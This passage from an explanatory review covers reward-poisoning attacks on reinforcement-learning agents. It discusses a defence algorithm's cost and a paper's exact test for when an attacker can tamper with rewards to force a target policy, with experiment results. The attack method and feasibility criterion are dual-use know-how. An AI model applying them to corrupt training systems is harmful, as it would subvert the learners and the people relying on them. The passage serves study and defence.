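The relaxation keeps the same dependence on $\epsilon$ and adds only a term that shrinks with more rounds, but the agents get a weaker kind of equilibrium and need a shared signal to coordinate their actions. The running time is quasi-polynomial, which is longer than polynomial but far shorter than exponential, and contains the term $(nd)^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$. For five agents, 10 features and a corruption level of 0.01, this term is about 67 million if the logarithm is natural. It grows as the corruption level falls, so a designer with nearly clean data might prefer to assume more corruption than there is.

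Neither paper reports experiments. The 2026 paper leaves implementing its algorithms and testing them in multi-agent environments to future work, so it is unknown whether they would beat simpler precautions, such as checking the range of the rewards and using medians, at corruption levels where the bounds give no useful guarantee.

### When the model itself resists poisoning

Some learning problems are hard to poison even if the learner has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attack is feasible against a single agent in a linear model. The attacker alters rewards during training to make the agent follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ in almost every episode. The attack counts as feasible only if the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

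The test looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that put the target policy ahead by the largest possible margin $g$:

$$\begin{aligned}g^*=\max_{g,\,\theta^\dagger}\ g\quad\text{subject to}\quad& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ g+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a),\\&\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\&\lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert_2\le\sqrt d.\end{aligned}$$

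The first two conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits, and the first applies to every action $a$ other than the target action. The second keeps the true rewards for target actions, so the attacker changes no rewards once the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attack is feasible exactly when $g^*$ is positive. Otherwise, against at least one standard learning algorithm, the attacker must keep changing rewards throughout training.

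The learner's choice of reward model can limit what an attacker can do. Suppose a car can drive at a low, medium or high speed, the three speeds are evenly spaced, and the learner assumes that reward is linear in speed. The estimated reward for medium speed is then always the average of the other two, so an attacker can push the car to either extreme but cannot make medium speed the only best choice. If the learner stored a separate reward for each speed, the attacker could make medium speed the best by lowering the other two rewards, unless the medium reward was already at the bottom of the allowed range. The linear model would also prevent the learner from discovering that medium speed is best if that were true.

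Unlike the two defence papers, this one includes experiments. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained agents on three nonlinear simulated control tasks and used a neural network to learn features that make the tasks approximately linear. They then applied the test to the learned features and attacked 100 environments of each predicted type.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attacker's goal reached | Predicted robust: attack failed |
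|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but between 7% and 12% of the attacks succeeded in environments that the test had classed as robust. The same task could also fall into either class, because each training run learned different features. A finding that a task is robust therefore applies to one learned representation of it and may not hold after retraining.
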